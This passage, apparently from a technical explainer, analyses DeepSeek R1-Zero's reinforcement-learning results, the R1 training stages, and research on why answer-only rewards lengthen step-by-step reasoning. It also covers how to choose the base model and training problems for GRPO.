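Memorised problems could also have inflated the results. DeepSeek took its mathematics training questions from contests held before 2023 and removed any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question. This filter can't catch paraphrased questions, and V3-Base's pretraining data ran to July 2024, months after the AIME. The 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad is a cleaner test because it took place after that date. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

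The largest gains came on hard problems. On MATH, a benchmark with difficulty levels from 1 to 5, accuracy on levels 1 to 3 soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. Accuracy on level 5 rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

The first version of the paper gave R1-Zero's AIME score as 71.0%, and neither version explains why the revised score is higher. The difference is too large to be chance alone, since DeepSeek averaged at least 16 responses to each problem. The most likely reason is extra training. The first version's accuracy curve stops soon after update 8,000, while the revised one continues to 10,400, and DeepSeek reports that accuracy and response length both jumped when it raised the length limit at update 8,200. The other scores fit this explanation only partly. R1-Zero's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 73.3% to 75.8% between versions,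 but its scores on MATH-500 and two programming benchmarks are exactly the same. A later version of the model would be very unlikely to match all three, so DeepSeek may have rerun only some of the tests.

DeepSeek also used nearly the same training method on a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B, for more than 10,000 updates. That model scored only 47.0% on AIME 2024. Another copy of Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned on responses that DeepSeek had collected while building R1, scored 72.6% with no reinforcement learning of its own. The same rewards and similar settings therefore produced much weaker reasoning when the base model was weaker, although the smaller model could reason well after it was trained on good examples.

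### What DeepSeek required and what it did not

The template and the format reward required R1-Zero to write some reasoning before its answer, so it did not start doing this on its own.

Neither the template nor the reward set a minimum length. A correct answer after one line of reasoning received the same reward as the same answer after 10,000 tokens of careful checking. DeepSeek left out any instruction to reflect or to follow a particular strategy, to see what would develop without one. Even so, the average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, with more checking and more changes of approach. Guo and colleagues call this self-evolution.

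The usual explanation for the growth in response length is that extra steps make a correct answer more likely, so training reinforces them along with it. Some of the growth may not be useful, however, because *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identifies a bias in GRPO's loss that can make wrong responses longer. The length limit also affected the growth. A response that reaches the limit before it states an answer can't earn the accuracy reward, so a low limit discourages long attempts. The jump at update 8,200 suggests that many responses had been reaching the old limit.

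### The "aha moment"

The best-known evidence from the run is a response from a partly trained version of the model. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x,\qquad a>1$$

The response squares both sides twice to get a fourth-degree equation in *x*. After some omitted text, it continues: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation to go through the solution step by step.

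This excerpt is weak evidence of useful self-correction. The algebra before the interruption is correct. The fourth-degree equation splits into two quadratics, one of which gives the only valid solution, (√(4*a* − 3) − 1)/2. After restarting, the model squares both sides again, and the excerpt ends before it reaches an answer. The excerpt shows that the model started over without being told to, but not whether starting over helped. The researchers also chose this response from millions.

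Three people listed ten words that might signal reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify", "but" and "however". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during R1-Zero's training. Responses also became much longer, so the count could have risen that much even if the words were no more common per thousand tokens. "But" and "however" also have many uses unrelated to checking one's work.

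The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, turned up occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after update 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* finds that such words often mark a place where the reasoning reconsiders something, so the rise probably reflects a real change in behaviour. However, DeepSeek doubled the length limit at update 8,200, and the sudden rise may be partly due to that change as well as to gradual learning. "Wait" may also have merely replaced other ways of introducing a reconsideration.

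### The faults, and the stages that led to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of thought. V3-Base's training data was mainly in those two languages, and the reward did not depend on which one the model used. However, ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, found little sign of this problem in its own tests. R1-Zero was also a poor general assistant, since its reinforcement learning had used only questions with checkable answers.

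DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and built DeepSeek-R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand long, readable solutions. Most began as correct R1-Zero responses, which people and DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote in a conversational style.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems again, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It collected about 600,000 solutions from the result by rejection sampling, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection.
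4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning on both reasoning problems and general requests, using learned reward models for the general ones.

Scores after each stage, in percent, show what the extra work achieved. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's response to a general request over a standard response.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
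|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 24.7 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 50.1 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 55.8 |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 (final) | 79.8 | 78.8 | 87.6 |

The finished R1 handles general requests far better than R1-Zero, but it scores only 1.9 points higher on AIME and 9.3 points lower on the olympiad. ARC Prize tested both models on its puzzles, and R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 15%. Reinforcement learning on the base model alone could therefore produce most of R1's mathematical ability.

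R1's reasoning reads like a person talking to themselves, largely because DeepSeek wanted it to. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while the rewritten solutions used to train R1 used "I", which DeepSeek believed users would find more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this style could win unwarranted trust, and that it reflects the company's engineering more than any human-like intelligence in the model. R1-Zero's responses are therefore better evidence than R1's of the behaviour that emerged from the reward.

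### From a small addition to the larger part of training

In the December 2026 lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 together at 0.14 million GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.66 million that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3-Base.

Some later models used more GPU-hours for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. By Lambert's figures, Reflection's Beam, released in October 2026, used about 7.1 million for reinforcement learning and fewer than 4.1 million for pretraining. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released a month later, used about four times as many for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, although Lambert had to estimate the number of chips used in pretraining. Reinforcement learning's share of the actual computation is somewhat smaller than its share of GPU-hours, because it spends much of its time generating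 responses, which uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity.

Developers now commonly include written-out reasoning in the later stages of pretraining, and Lambert doubts that any base model with minimal chain-of-thought ability still exists. If a team repeated the R1-Zero recipe on a current base model, the model would probably start with much more of the behaviour that DeepSeek saw emerge during training.

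## Why a right-or-wrong reward favours step-by-step responses

R1-Zero's responses grew much longer during training, although its reward did not favour length. The main explanation is a selection effect. Suppose a model sometimes writes out intermediate steps and sometimes answers straight away, and is right more often when it writes the steps. Step-by-step responses then make up a larger share of the correct responses than of all responses, so an update that makes correct responses more likely also makes step-by-step responses more likely, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

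### The arithmetic of selection

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in a task simple enough to calculate by hand. The model gets a list of bits, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product, called the parity. For the bits +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, a long response contains the running products +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, the last of which is the answer. A short response contains only the answer.

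Suppose a quarter of the model's responses are long and always right, and the rest are short guesses that are right half the time. Out of 1,000 responses, all 250 long ones and 375 of the 750 short ones are correct, for a total of 625. Long responses therefore make up 40% of the correct ones. If the model learns to reproduce the mix of long and short responses among its correct ones, 40% of its next batch will be long, up from 25%.

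Repeating this takes the share to 57% and then 73%. If *q* is the share of long responses, each round changes it to

$$q_{\text{new}}=\frac{q}{q+(1-q)/2}=\frac{2q}{1+q}$$

The filter keeps every long response and half of the short ones, so the odds of a long response double each round.

GRPO keeps the wrong responses and gives them negative advantages, but it still favours the long responses. At a success rate of 62.5%, a correct response in a large group has an advantage of +0.77 and a wrong one has −1.29. All the long responses are correct, so their average advantage is +0.77. Only half of the short ones are correct, so their average is −0.26. The last two columns of this table give these averages for the later mixes.

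| Rounds of filtering | Share of long responses | Success rate | Average GRPO advantage, long | Average GRPO advantage, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 62.5% | +0.77 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 40% | 70% | +0.65 | −0.44 |
| 2 | 57% | 79% | +0.52 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 73% | 86% | +0.40 | −1.06 |

Real step-by-step responses are not always right. If long responses are right at a rate *a* and short ones at a rate *b*, then for a large group

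$$\bar A_{\text{long}}=\frac{(1-q)(a-b)}{\sigma},\qquad \bar A_{\text{short}}=-\frac{q\,(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is again the standard deviation of the rewards. The direction of the push depends only on which kind of response is right more often. Under the filtering method, the odds of a long response are multiplied by *a*/*b* each round, so even a modest advantage adds up. If long responses succeed 30% of the time and short ones 25%, the odds grow by a fifth per round, and long responses go from 1% of the total to a majority in 26 rounds.

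### Parity in practice

Parity suits this test because answering directly is very hard to learn. A rule that ignores just one of 50 bits is right only half the time, no better than a guess. A partly correct rule therefore provides no training signal, and researchers believe that standard neural networks need exponentially many examples to learn parity in one step. In a long response, each token is the previous product multiplied by one more bit, which is easy to learn.

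Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to predict the next token in a mixture of long and short examples. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.) When the inputs had 50 bits and a quarter of the examples were long, the models soon learned the long format but kept guessing in the short one. Their sampled responses were long about as often as the training examples were, and their accuracy matched the formula (1 + *q*)/2, which gives 62.5% for *q* = 0.25.

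The outcome was different under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token instead of sampling. When long examples made up less than about a third of the data, greedy accuracy stayed near 50%, even after 12.8 million training sequences. Above a third, it reached 100%.

The one-third threshold comes from the model's choice at the second token. Every long response begins with the first bit. A short response is only the parity, which matches the first bit half the time, and a model that can't compute the parity can't tell when. The first bit is therefore always the more probable first token, and greedy decoding picks it. The model then either continues or stops. Among examples that begin with the first bit, the share that continue is 2*q*/(1 + *q*), which exceeds one half only if *q* is above 1/3. When a quarter of the examples are long, continuing has a probability of only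 40%, so greedy decoding stops and gives the first bit as its answer.

Reinforcement learning moved the models past this threshold quickly. Tsilivis and colleagues tried GRPO with four responses per prompt, a plain policy gradient, and STaR, a form of repeated rejection sampling. In a model that started with a quarter of its responses long, greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% after training on a tiny fraction of the number of sequences used in pretraining, and responses grew from 1 token to 50. The main exception was STaR, which was unstable when sampling was very random and the reward depended only on the final answer.

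The model had to learn the long format before this could work. When GRPO started after too little pretraining, responses could grow longer without becoming accurate. When only 5% of examples were long, reinforcement learning was unreliable if it started after 20,000 pretraining steps and succeeded more often if it started after 50,000.

### What the parity theorems prove

Tsilivis and colleagues also proved a version of these results for a simpler model, a series of linear predictors with one for each output position. Their first theorem shows that, after a number of pretraining steps that grows only polynomially with the number of bits, the model writes long, correct responses about as often as they appear in the data. It also shows that greedy decoding fails if these responses make up less than one third of the data.

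The second theorem covers reinforcement learning with STaR. It guarantees perfect greedy accuracy after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of (1 − *q*)/*q*, because the odds of a long response double each round. By this idealised arithmetic, a model needs one round to pass one third if it starts at 25%, four if it starts at 5%, and 19 if it starts at one in a million. But each round must be larger when long responses are rarer, so that it contains enough of them to learn from. The guarantee therefore fails if their share shrinks exponentially as the number of bits grows.

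The experiments are closer to DeepSeek's training than the theorem is, because they used real transformers, GRPO and rewards based only on the final answer. The theorem's reward also checks every running product in a long response, so the theorem does not prove that rewarding the answer alone is enough. Both the theorem and the main experiments assume that pretraining contains complete, correct demonstrations of the method.

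Tsilivis and colleagues relaxed that last assumption by adding errors to the demonstrations. In one test, each running product had a 10% chance of being wrong, and errors carried over into later products. Pretrained models then did about as well as guessing, but some combinations of training method and sampling temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) still produced accurate models. The simple arithmetic doesn't readily explain this result, because the long responses had almost no visible advantage at the start.

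In another variation, some examples skipped every other product. Models learned this medium-length format later in pretraining than the long one. Reinforcement learning from an early checkpoint produced almost all long responses, while starting from a late checkpoint produced a mix of long and medium ones. Adding a length penalty made the late model accurate and brief, but it made training from the early checkpoint fail because the model could not yet use the shorter format.

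### Multiplication and school mathematics

Parity is artificial in that a blind guess is right half the time, whereas guessing almost never works in multiplication. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch to multiply two numbers with the same number of digits. Some training examples showed the full grade-school working, and the others gave only the answer.

A random guess at the product of two five-digit numbers is right about once in ten billion tries. Nearly every correct response is therefore long, and keeping only the correct responses would remove almost all the short ones in a single round. When a quarter of the pretraining examples were long, accuracy under greedy decoding stayed near 0% in pretraining, then rose rapidly under GRPO, along with response length. The rise in accuracy overstates how much the model learned under GRPO, because a model that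 has mastered the long format already solves about a quarter of the problems when its responses are sampled. With seven-digit numbers and only 10% long examples, none of three models learned the step-by-step method in pretraining, and reinforcement learning then failed.

The researchers also tested Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained model from Meta, on the GSM8K word problems. They first fine-tuned it on solutions after removing the reasoning from 95% of them. Early in the GRPO run, the model often put filler such as "reasoning process here" between the thinking tags and then guessed. As training went on, it wrote real solutions more often, and it soon matched a model fine-tuned on examples that all included reasoning.

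Its accuracy and response length then kept rising, and its responses began to differ from the fine-tuning examples. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the model drew on the few worked solutions in the fine-tuning data during the first phase and on its pretraining during the second. The parity arithmetic explains only the first phase, since it treats the long format as fixed.

When the fine-tuning data contained no reasoning, only two of the checkpoints improved substantially under GRPO, and their responses did not get longer. When 1% of the examples contained reasoning, response length and accuracy rose together from almost every checkpoint. Where length did not grow, accuracy levelled off at a low value. Llama had seen a lot of mathematics before these experiments, so they isolate the effect less cleanly than the parity test does, but the results fit the selection explanation.

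### Why some problems need written steps

In the parity task, steps help because they make the problem easier to learn. A shallow transformer can represent parity in one step, but training has great trouble finding the right parameters. Other problems require steps because of how transformers compute.

A transformer passes text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can combine information from many positions at once, but only later layers can use its result. A model with 40 layers therefore has about 40 sequential stages of computation before it must produce a token. That token becomes part of the input, and the next pass starts from the first layer. Written steps let the model carry intermediate results from one pass to the next, so the number of sequential stages can grow with the length of the response.

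*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made this precise by comparing transformers with circuits built from simple logic gates. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and no intermediate tokens can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. With *T* intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve, provided its internal vectors grow slightly with input length.

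Li and colleagues trained transformers on three problems thought to require serial work. One was to follow five objects through a long list of rearrangements. A model that writes the new order after each rearrangement only has to carry out one at a time, while a model that must answer at once has to combine the whole list within its layers. On all three problems, a few layers were enough when the models wrote out steps, but without them the models needed many layers or failed altogether.

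The number of steps also matters. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little, while a number proportional to the input length adds considerably more. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly 10 steps versus 1,000. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys many such results, which differ in what they assume about attention and numerical precision.

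These results concern what happens as problems get larger, so a large model might still solve a particular short problem in one pass. They also concern what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters, and don't show whether training on right-or-wrong rewards would find that setting.

### Following a chain

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, address that question with a task that requires steps. The prompt describes two separate chains of numbered points, such as 3→8→1→6 and 5→2→7→4, by listing their links in arbitrary order. It also gives a starting point, and the model has to find the end of that point's chain. If the start is 8, the answer is 6. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it receives a reward of 1 if that end is correct.

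Their first theorem shows that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task reliably for all chain lengths if it must answer at once or after a fixed number of intermediate steps. The proof shows that such a transformer could also track five objects through a list of rearrangements, which would contradict a widely believed conjecture about circuits.

A single layer is enough if the model can write any number of steps. It can look up the link that leaves the current point, write the next point, and repeat. But it could also move back and forth along the correct chain for thousands of steps before reaching the end. Both methods earn nearly the same reward, so it's not obvious that training should lead to the efficient one.

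The proof that it does depends on the risk of losing the way. Suppose that a model moves forward along its chain, but at each step has a 20% chance of jumping to a random place on either chain. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end. For a start *k* steps from the end, the success rate is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times0.8^{k}$$

The success rate is 82% for two steps and 55% for ten. In this simplified picture, reaching the end sooner gives the model fewer chances to jump and so raises its success rate. Backward steps do the opposite. Training therefore favours the direct route, even though the reward has no term for length.

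### Why easy examples matter

The same formula shows why a model learns so little from hard examples alone. When the starting point is 50 steps from the end, the success rate is 50.0007%, almost the same as guessing. Reducing the chance of a jump from 20% to 19% raises success on two-step problems by 0.8 percentage points. On 50-step problems, it raises success by only 0.0006 percentage points, far too little to detect among random successes and failures.

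Easy examples get around this because the model uses the same rule for every link, so learning to follow links more reliably on short routes also makes it more reliable on long ones. Once the chance of a jump falls to 1%, the model succeeds on 80% of the 50-step problems, and the reward on those problems becomes informative.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove both halves of this claim. If a fixed share of training examples start within a constant distance of the end, training brings the probability of moving forward at each step as close to 1 as desired. The time needed grows with the square of the chain length, and the learned rule works from any starting point. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the chain length.

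The proofs cover a one-layer transformer with linear attention, in which only some of the parameters change. They use exact average gradients instead of sampled updates, which removes random noise. They also assume that the model already prefers forward steps to backward ones by a small margin. The theorem about easy examples also requires every training example to be either easy or hard, with none in between, but the researchers think this condition is a by-product of the proof.

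They then trained one-layer models with ordinary sampled updates and without most of these restrictions. On chains of 12 points, the trained model solved 99.3% of test problems and took the direct route on 94.2%. Another model, trained only on starts within four steps of the end, solved every test problem by the direct route, including those that required 11 steps.

### The same experiment with pretrained models

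Ran-Milo and colleagues next used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model from Alibaba, on systems of equations. Each problem has 15 variables, each equal to 0 or 1, and lists its equations in random order. For example, one variable might equal the remainder when the sum of two others is divided by 2. The model must find the value of one target variable. A problem's difficulty is the length of the longest chain of dependent equations leading to the target, which is 14 in the hardest problems.

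The reward depended only on the final answer and the required tags. The accuracies below are for the hardest problems. The second column shows results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which the researchers trained the same way.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| All levels from 1 to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Levels 1 to 10 only | 91.6% | 98.6% |

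Since every answer is 0 or 1, the scores in the first row are close to what guessing would give. The models that trained on the hardest level alone therefore learned almost nothing, while models that had never trained on that level solved more than 90% of its problems. Variety alone doesn't explain the difference, because training Qwen on levels 5, 10 and 15 gave 96.8%, while levels 13, 14 and 15 gave 52.9%. Training only on very easy problems also did not carry over to the hardest ones.

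The failed runs often earned rewards, because a guess is right half the time. A group of eight guesses therefore has mixed scores more than 99% of the time, so GRPO computes nonzero advantages for it, but those advantages reflect luck. If the model guessed in a task with many possible answers, nearly every group would be all wrong and would produce no update.

To see how the trained model reached its answers, Ran-Milo and colleagues gave it a simpler version of the task, in which the relevant variables form a single chain. An efficient solution traces the chain back from the target to a known value and then computes forward. They sampled 100 correct solutions and classified them using another language model, GPT-5.1, which labelled 98 as following this procedure.

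That figure shows how the trained model succeeds, but not that training taught the model the procedure. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct could already write step-by-step solutions, and the prompt told it to show its reasoning. The experiment is therefore better evidence that answer-only rewards can make a model's steps reliable than that they can make it start writing steps.

### What selection needs

Selection works only if some of the model's responses already contain useful steps. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, consider a harder version of parity in which only some of the bits count, and the model doesn't know which. It goes through the list and decides at each bit whether to include it. If the model starts by choosing at random, one right decision helps only when all the others are right too. With 20 bits, getting one decision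 right instead of wrong raises the chance of success by about 1 in 500,000. Tsilivis and colleagues' models avoided this search because they had already seen the whole method in pretraining.

The steps must also raise the chance of a correct answer. Barzilai and colleagues turn this into an exact condition for a simplified model that learns only from its correct responses. They divide the chance of success when the model takes a given step by the chance when it does something else at that point. The average update makes the step more likely if this ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. When the ratio is clearly above 1 for every correct step, the number of updates needed grows at most with the square of the number of steps.

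This ratio depends on the rest of the model's behaviour, so training can reinforce the wrong method. In one of their examples, the model makes two choices, each between method A and method B. Choosing A both times always gives the right answer, choosing B both times gives the right answer for half of the prompts, and mixing the two always gives a wrong answer. If the model picks A with probability *p*₀ each time, then choosing A first succeeds with probability *p*₀, because the second choice must also be A. Choosing B first succeeds with probability (1 − *p*₀)/2. A is therefore the better first choice only if *p*₀ is above 1/3. A model that starts above this value learns to choose A and is always right, while one that starts below it learns to choose B and is right for half of the prompts.

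Finally, useful steps must earn the reward often enough to affect training. Suppose a model never solves a problem by guessing but solves it step by step once in 1,000 attempts. If every question were this hard, about 40% of updates would contain a success with R1-Zero's 512 responses per update. If the success rate were one in a million, about one update in 2,000 would.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, prove that training on problems of mixed difficulty can keep producing such successes. Their model is a small transformer that can already perform each operation and must learn to apply several in the right order. When rewarded only for the final answer, it learns short sequences, but for long ones the gradient is exponentially small at the start of training. Supervised training on every step does not have this problem.

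If the training problems range smoothly from short to long, progress on each length makes the next one learnable. If large gaps separate the lengths, training stalls for long periods before performance suddenly improves. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models on multiplication problems with different mixtures of digit lengths. This agrees with the results of Ran-Milo and colleagues and suggests that the choice of training problems matters a great deal.

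None of these conditions requires the steps to cause the correct answer, so GRPO also reinforces habits that merely tend to appear in correct responses.

### When steps do not help

The formula for the average advantages also covers tasks in which extra steps are useless or harmful. If long and short responses are equally accurate, both averages are zero and selection favours neither. If short responses are more accurate, training should make responses shorter. Suppose half of a model's responses are long and half are short, and the long ones are right 60% of the time and the short ones 80%. The average advantage is −0.22 for the long ones and +0.22 for the short ones. Under repeated filtering, the share of long responses would fall from 50% to 43% after one round and to 19% after five.

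Writing out steps could lower accuracy, because each step is a chance to make a mistake and a long response may hit the length limit before it reaches an answer. Steps also may not help with questions that depend mainly on recognising or recalling something.

Responses get shorter in some runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained with ordinary GRPO to answer questions about sound. The model learned to give brief answers without any reasoning, so its responses shrank almost to nothing. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response length of two models trained on programming problems also fell, unlike that of R1-Zero.

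The same model's responses can grow or shrink depending on the training problems. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports two training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images and text, using a close relative of GRPO. The model's responses became much shorter when it trained on visual questions alone, but grew when the researchers added mathematics problems.

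Training on right-or-wrong rewards does not always lengthen responses the way it did for R1-Zero. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), the starting model averaged 466 tokens on a set of MATH problems, and the trained models averaged between 433 and 557. On open-ended requests, the models trained with verifiable rewards wrote about 440 tokens, down from 668 before training.

These cases fit the selection argument but don't test it directly, because length can change for other reasons, including how the loss treats long responses. A direct test would sample several responses to the same prompt from the model before training and check whether the longer ones are right more often. The comparison has to be within prompts, as it is in GRPO, because models tend to write more on hard problems and also get them wrong more often. Across a whole benchmark, long responses can therefore look less accurate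 even when the extra steps help on every problem.

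## Choosing the starting model and the problems

A right-or-wrong reward works only if the model already writes some useful steps and solves the training problems some of the time. Both conditions depend largely on which starting model and problems a team chooses.

### Habits that some models already have

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but after 250 steps of training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. The researchers used PPO with four responses per prompt because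 it was more stable than GRPO across settings, though the two methods performed similarly.

To explain why reinforcement learning improved Qwen more than Llama, researchers examined four habits: checking a result, abandoning an approach that fails (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. They used GPT-4o-mini, another language model, to count these habits in the responses. Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. Around training step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, with more checking and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout. The larger Llama-3.1-70B also rarely backtracked, so size alone did not produce the habits.

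Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that the habits caused the improvement. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular habits, then ran the same reinforcement learning. With solutions that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. With empty chains of thought, or chains of meaningless filler of the same length, it stayed at 30% to 35%, so longer responses alone were not enough.

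Fine-tuning on solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as fine-tuning on correct solutions. This fits the selection account, because fine-tuning only has to supply the habits, and reinforcement learning can later strengthen the ones that lead to correct answers. In models that had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but reduced the other two.

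The habits can also come from pretraining. Gandhi and colleagues found few of them in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text. They used one collection to build two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, the first rich in the habits and the second nearly free of them, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both in the same format. Llama matched Qwen's results under reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the first set, but improved little after pretraining on the second.

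The controls make this good evidence of cause and effect, but only for one puzzle, Countdown, and two small models. Countdown suits trial and error unusually well, so backtracking may matter less on other problems.

### What the base model can do before training

DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point of R1-Zero, already had some of these habits. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested it and several other base models on 500 MATH questions, using R1-Zero's prompt template for V3-Base. Nearly all of them sometimes reflected on their own work. One V3-Base response contains the words "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero did this more often than V3-Base, so its training seems to have amplified an existing habit. R1-Zero's reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate than its others, but this may be because models reflect more on harder questions.

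The same tests showed that a prompt template can hide much of a model's ability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, 26.5% with Qwen's own template, and 0.0% with R1-Zero's. A training run that started with R1-Zero's template could gain 38 points just by recovering what the model could already do. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that Qwen's pretraining included questions joined directly to their answers, which would explain why the question alone worked best.

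A simple test before training is to measure pass@8 with the intended problems and template. If eight attempts almost never include a correct one, the model will have little to learn from in a run with small groups.

Choosing a base model now also means choosing how much reasoning data it has already been trained on. Developers add most of this data in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning that Lambert calls crucial for reinforcement learning at scale.

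### How often a group teaches nothing

For a prompt with success rate *p*, the chance that all *G* responses in a group get the same score, so that the rewards add nothing to the update, is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

At a success rate of 1%, that is 85% for groups of 16 and 53% for groups of 64.

Groups with mixed scores also differ in how strongly they change the model. Bay and Yearick's formula multiplies the difference between the average directions of the correct and the wrong responses by σ, the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a large group, this factor is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). It becomes *p*(1 − *p*) if the method skips the division by the standard deviation.

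| Success rate | Groups of 16 that teach nothing | Groups of 64 that teach nothing | Pull with the division | Pull without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | almost none | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 85% | 53% | 0.099 | 0.0099 |

With division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a prompt the model solves 1% of the time gets about a fifth of the weight of one it solves 50% of the time. Without the division, it gets only one twenty-fifth. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) derives the same weighting factor and notes that it doesn't determine the size of the update alone, because the difference between the average update directions for right and wrong answers also varies between prompts. The factor of 0.099 for a prompt solved 1% of the time also assumes a very large group. When groups whose answers all get the same reward are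 included, the average factor for such a prompt is 0.037 for groups of 16 and 0.067 for groups of 64.

These numbers are consistent with the earlier comparison with rejection sampling, in which GRPO gave a prompt with a 5% success rate more than twice the weight of one at 50%. Those weights multiply the gradient of the success rate, which equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the same difference in directions and so tends to be small for hard prompts. Dividing by σ only partly offsets this. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls the extra weight a difficulty bias and removes the division in its corrected loss.

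Problems that the starting model never solves are common. *SPEED-RL* (2025) sampled 50 responses to each of 1,000 problems from DAPO-17k, a widely used mathematics collection. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B never solved 34% of them, and the 7-billion-parameter version never solved 25.8%. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in 32 attempts.

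### Filtering by measured success rate

One remedy is to sample a few responses to each problem and keep the problems that the model solves sometimes but not always, though a few responses give a poor estimate of the success rate. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, it will fail all of eight attempts 66% of the time, so a filter based on eight attempts would usually discard that problem. Yet a group of 64 responses to the same problem would include both right and wrong answers 96% of the time.

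Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, tested how consistently problems are labelled hard, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,023 MATH problems. They labelled a problem hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time, then repeated the labelling with new responses. With 8 to 16 responses per problem, the overlap between two sets of hard problems (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was only 0.63 to 0.73. They estimate that an overlap of 0.90 would take about 242 responses per problem.

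A single measurement also goes out of date as the model improves, so an alternative is to screen problems throughout training. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) first samples a few responses to each of three times as many problems as it needs, then generates full groups only for the promising ones. It permanently removes problems that the model has fully solved. This loses little: in a GRPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 81.2% of the problems fully solved in the second pass over the data were also fully solved in the third. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, instead keeps sampling until it has a full batch of groups with mixed scores, which wastes the responses it discards.

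Problems that a model can already solve can still be useful for training. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, start the model partway through reasoning that tends to fail, so that it has to practise recovering. This could keep a limited supply of problems useful for longer as models improve.

### Predicting which problems are of middling difficulty

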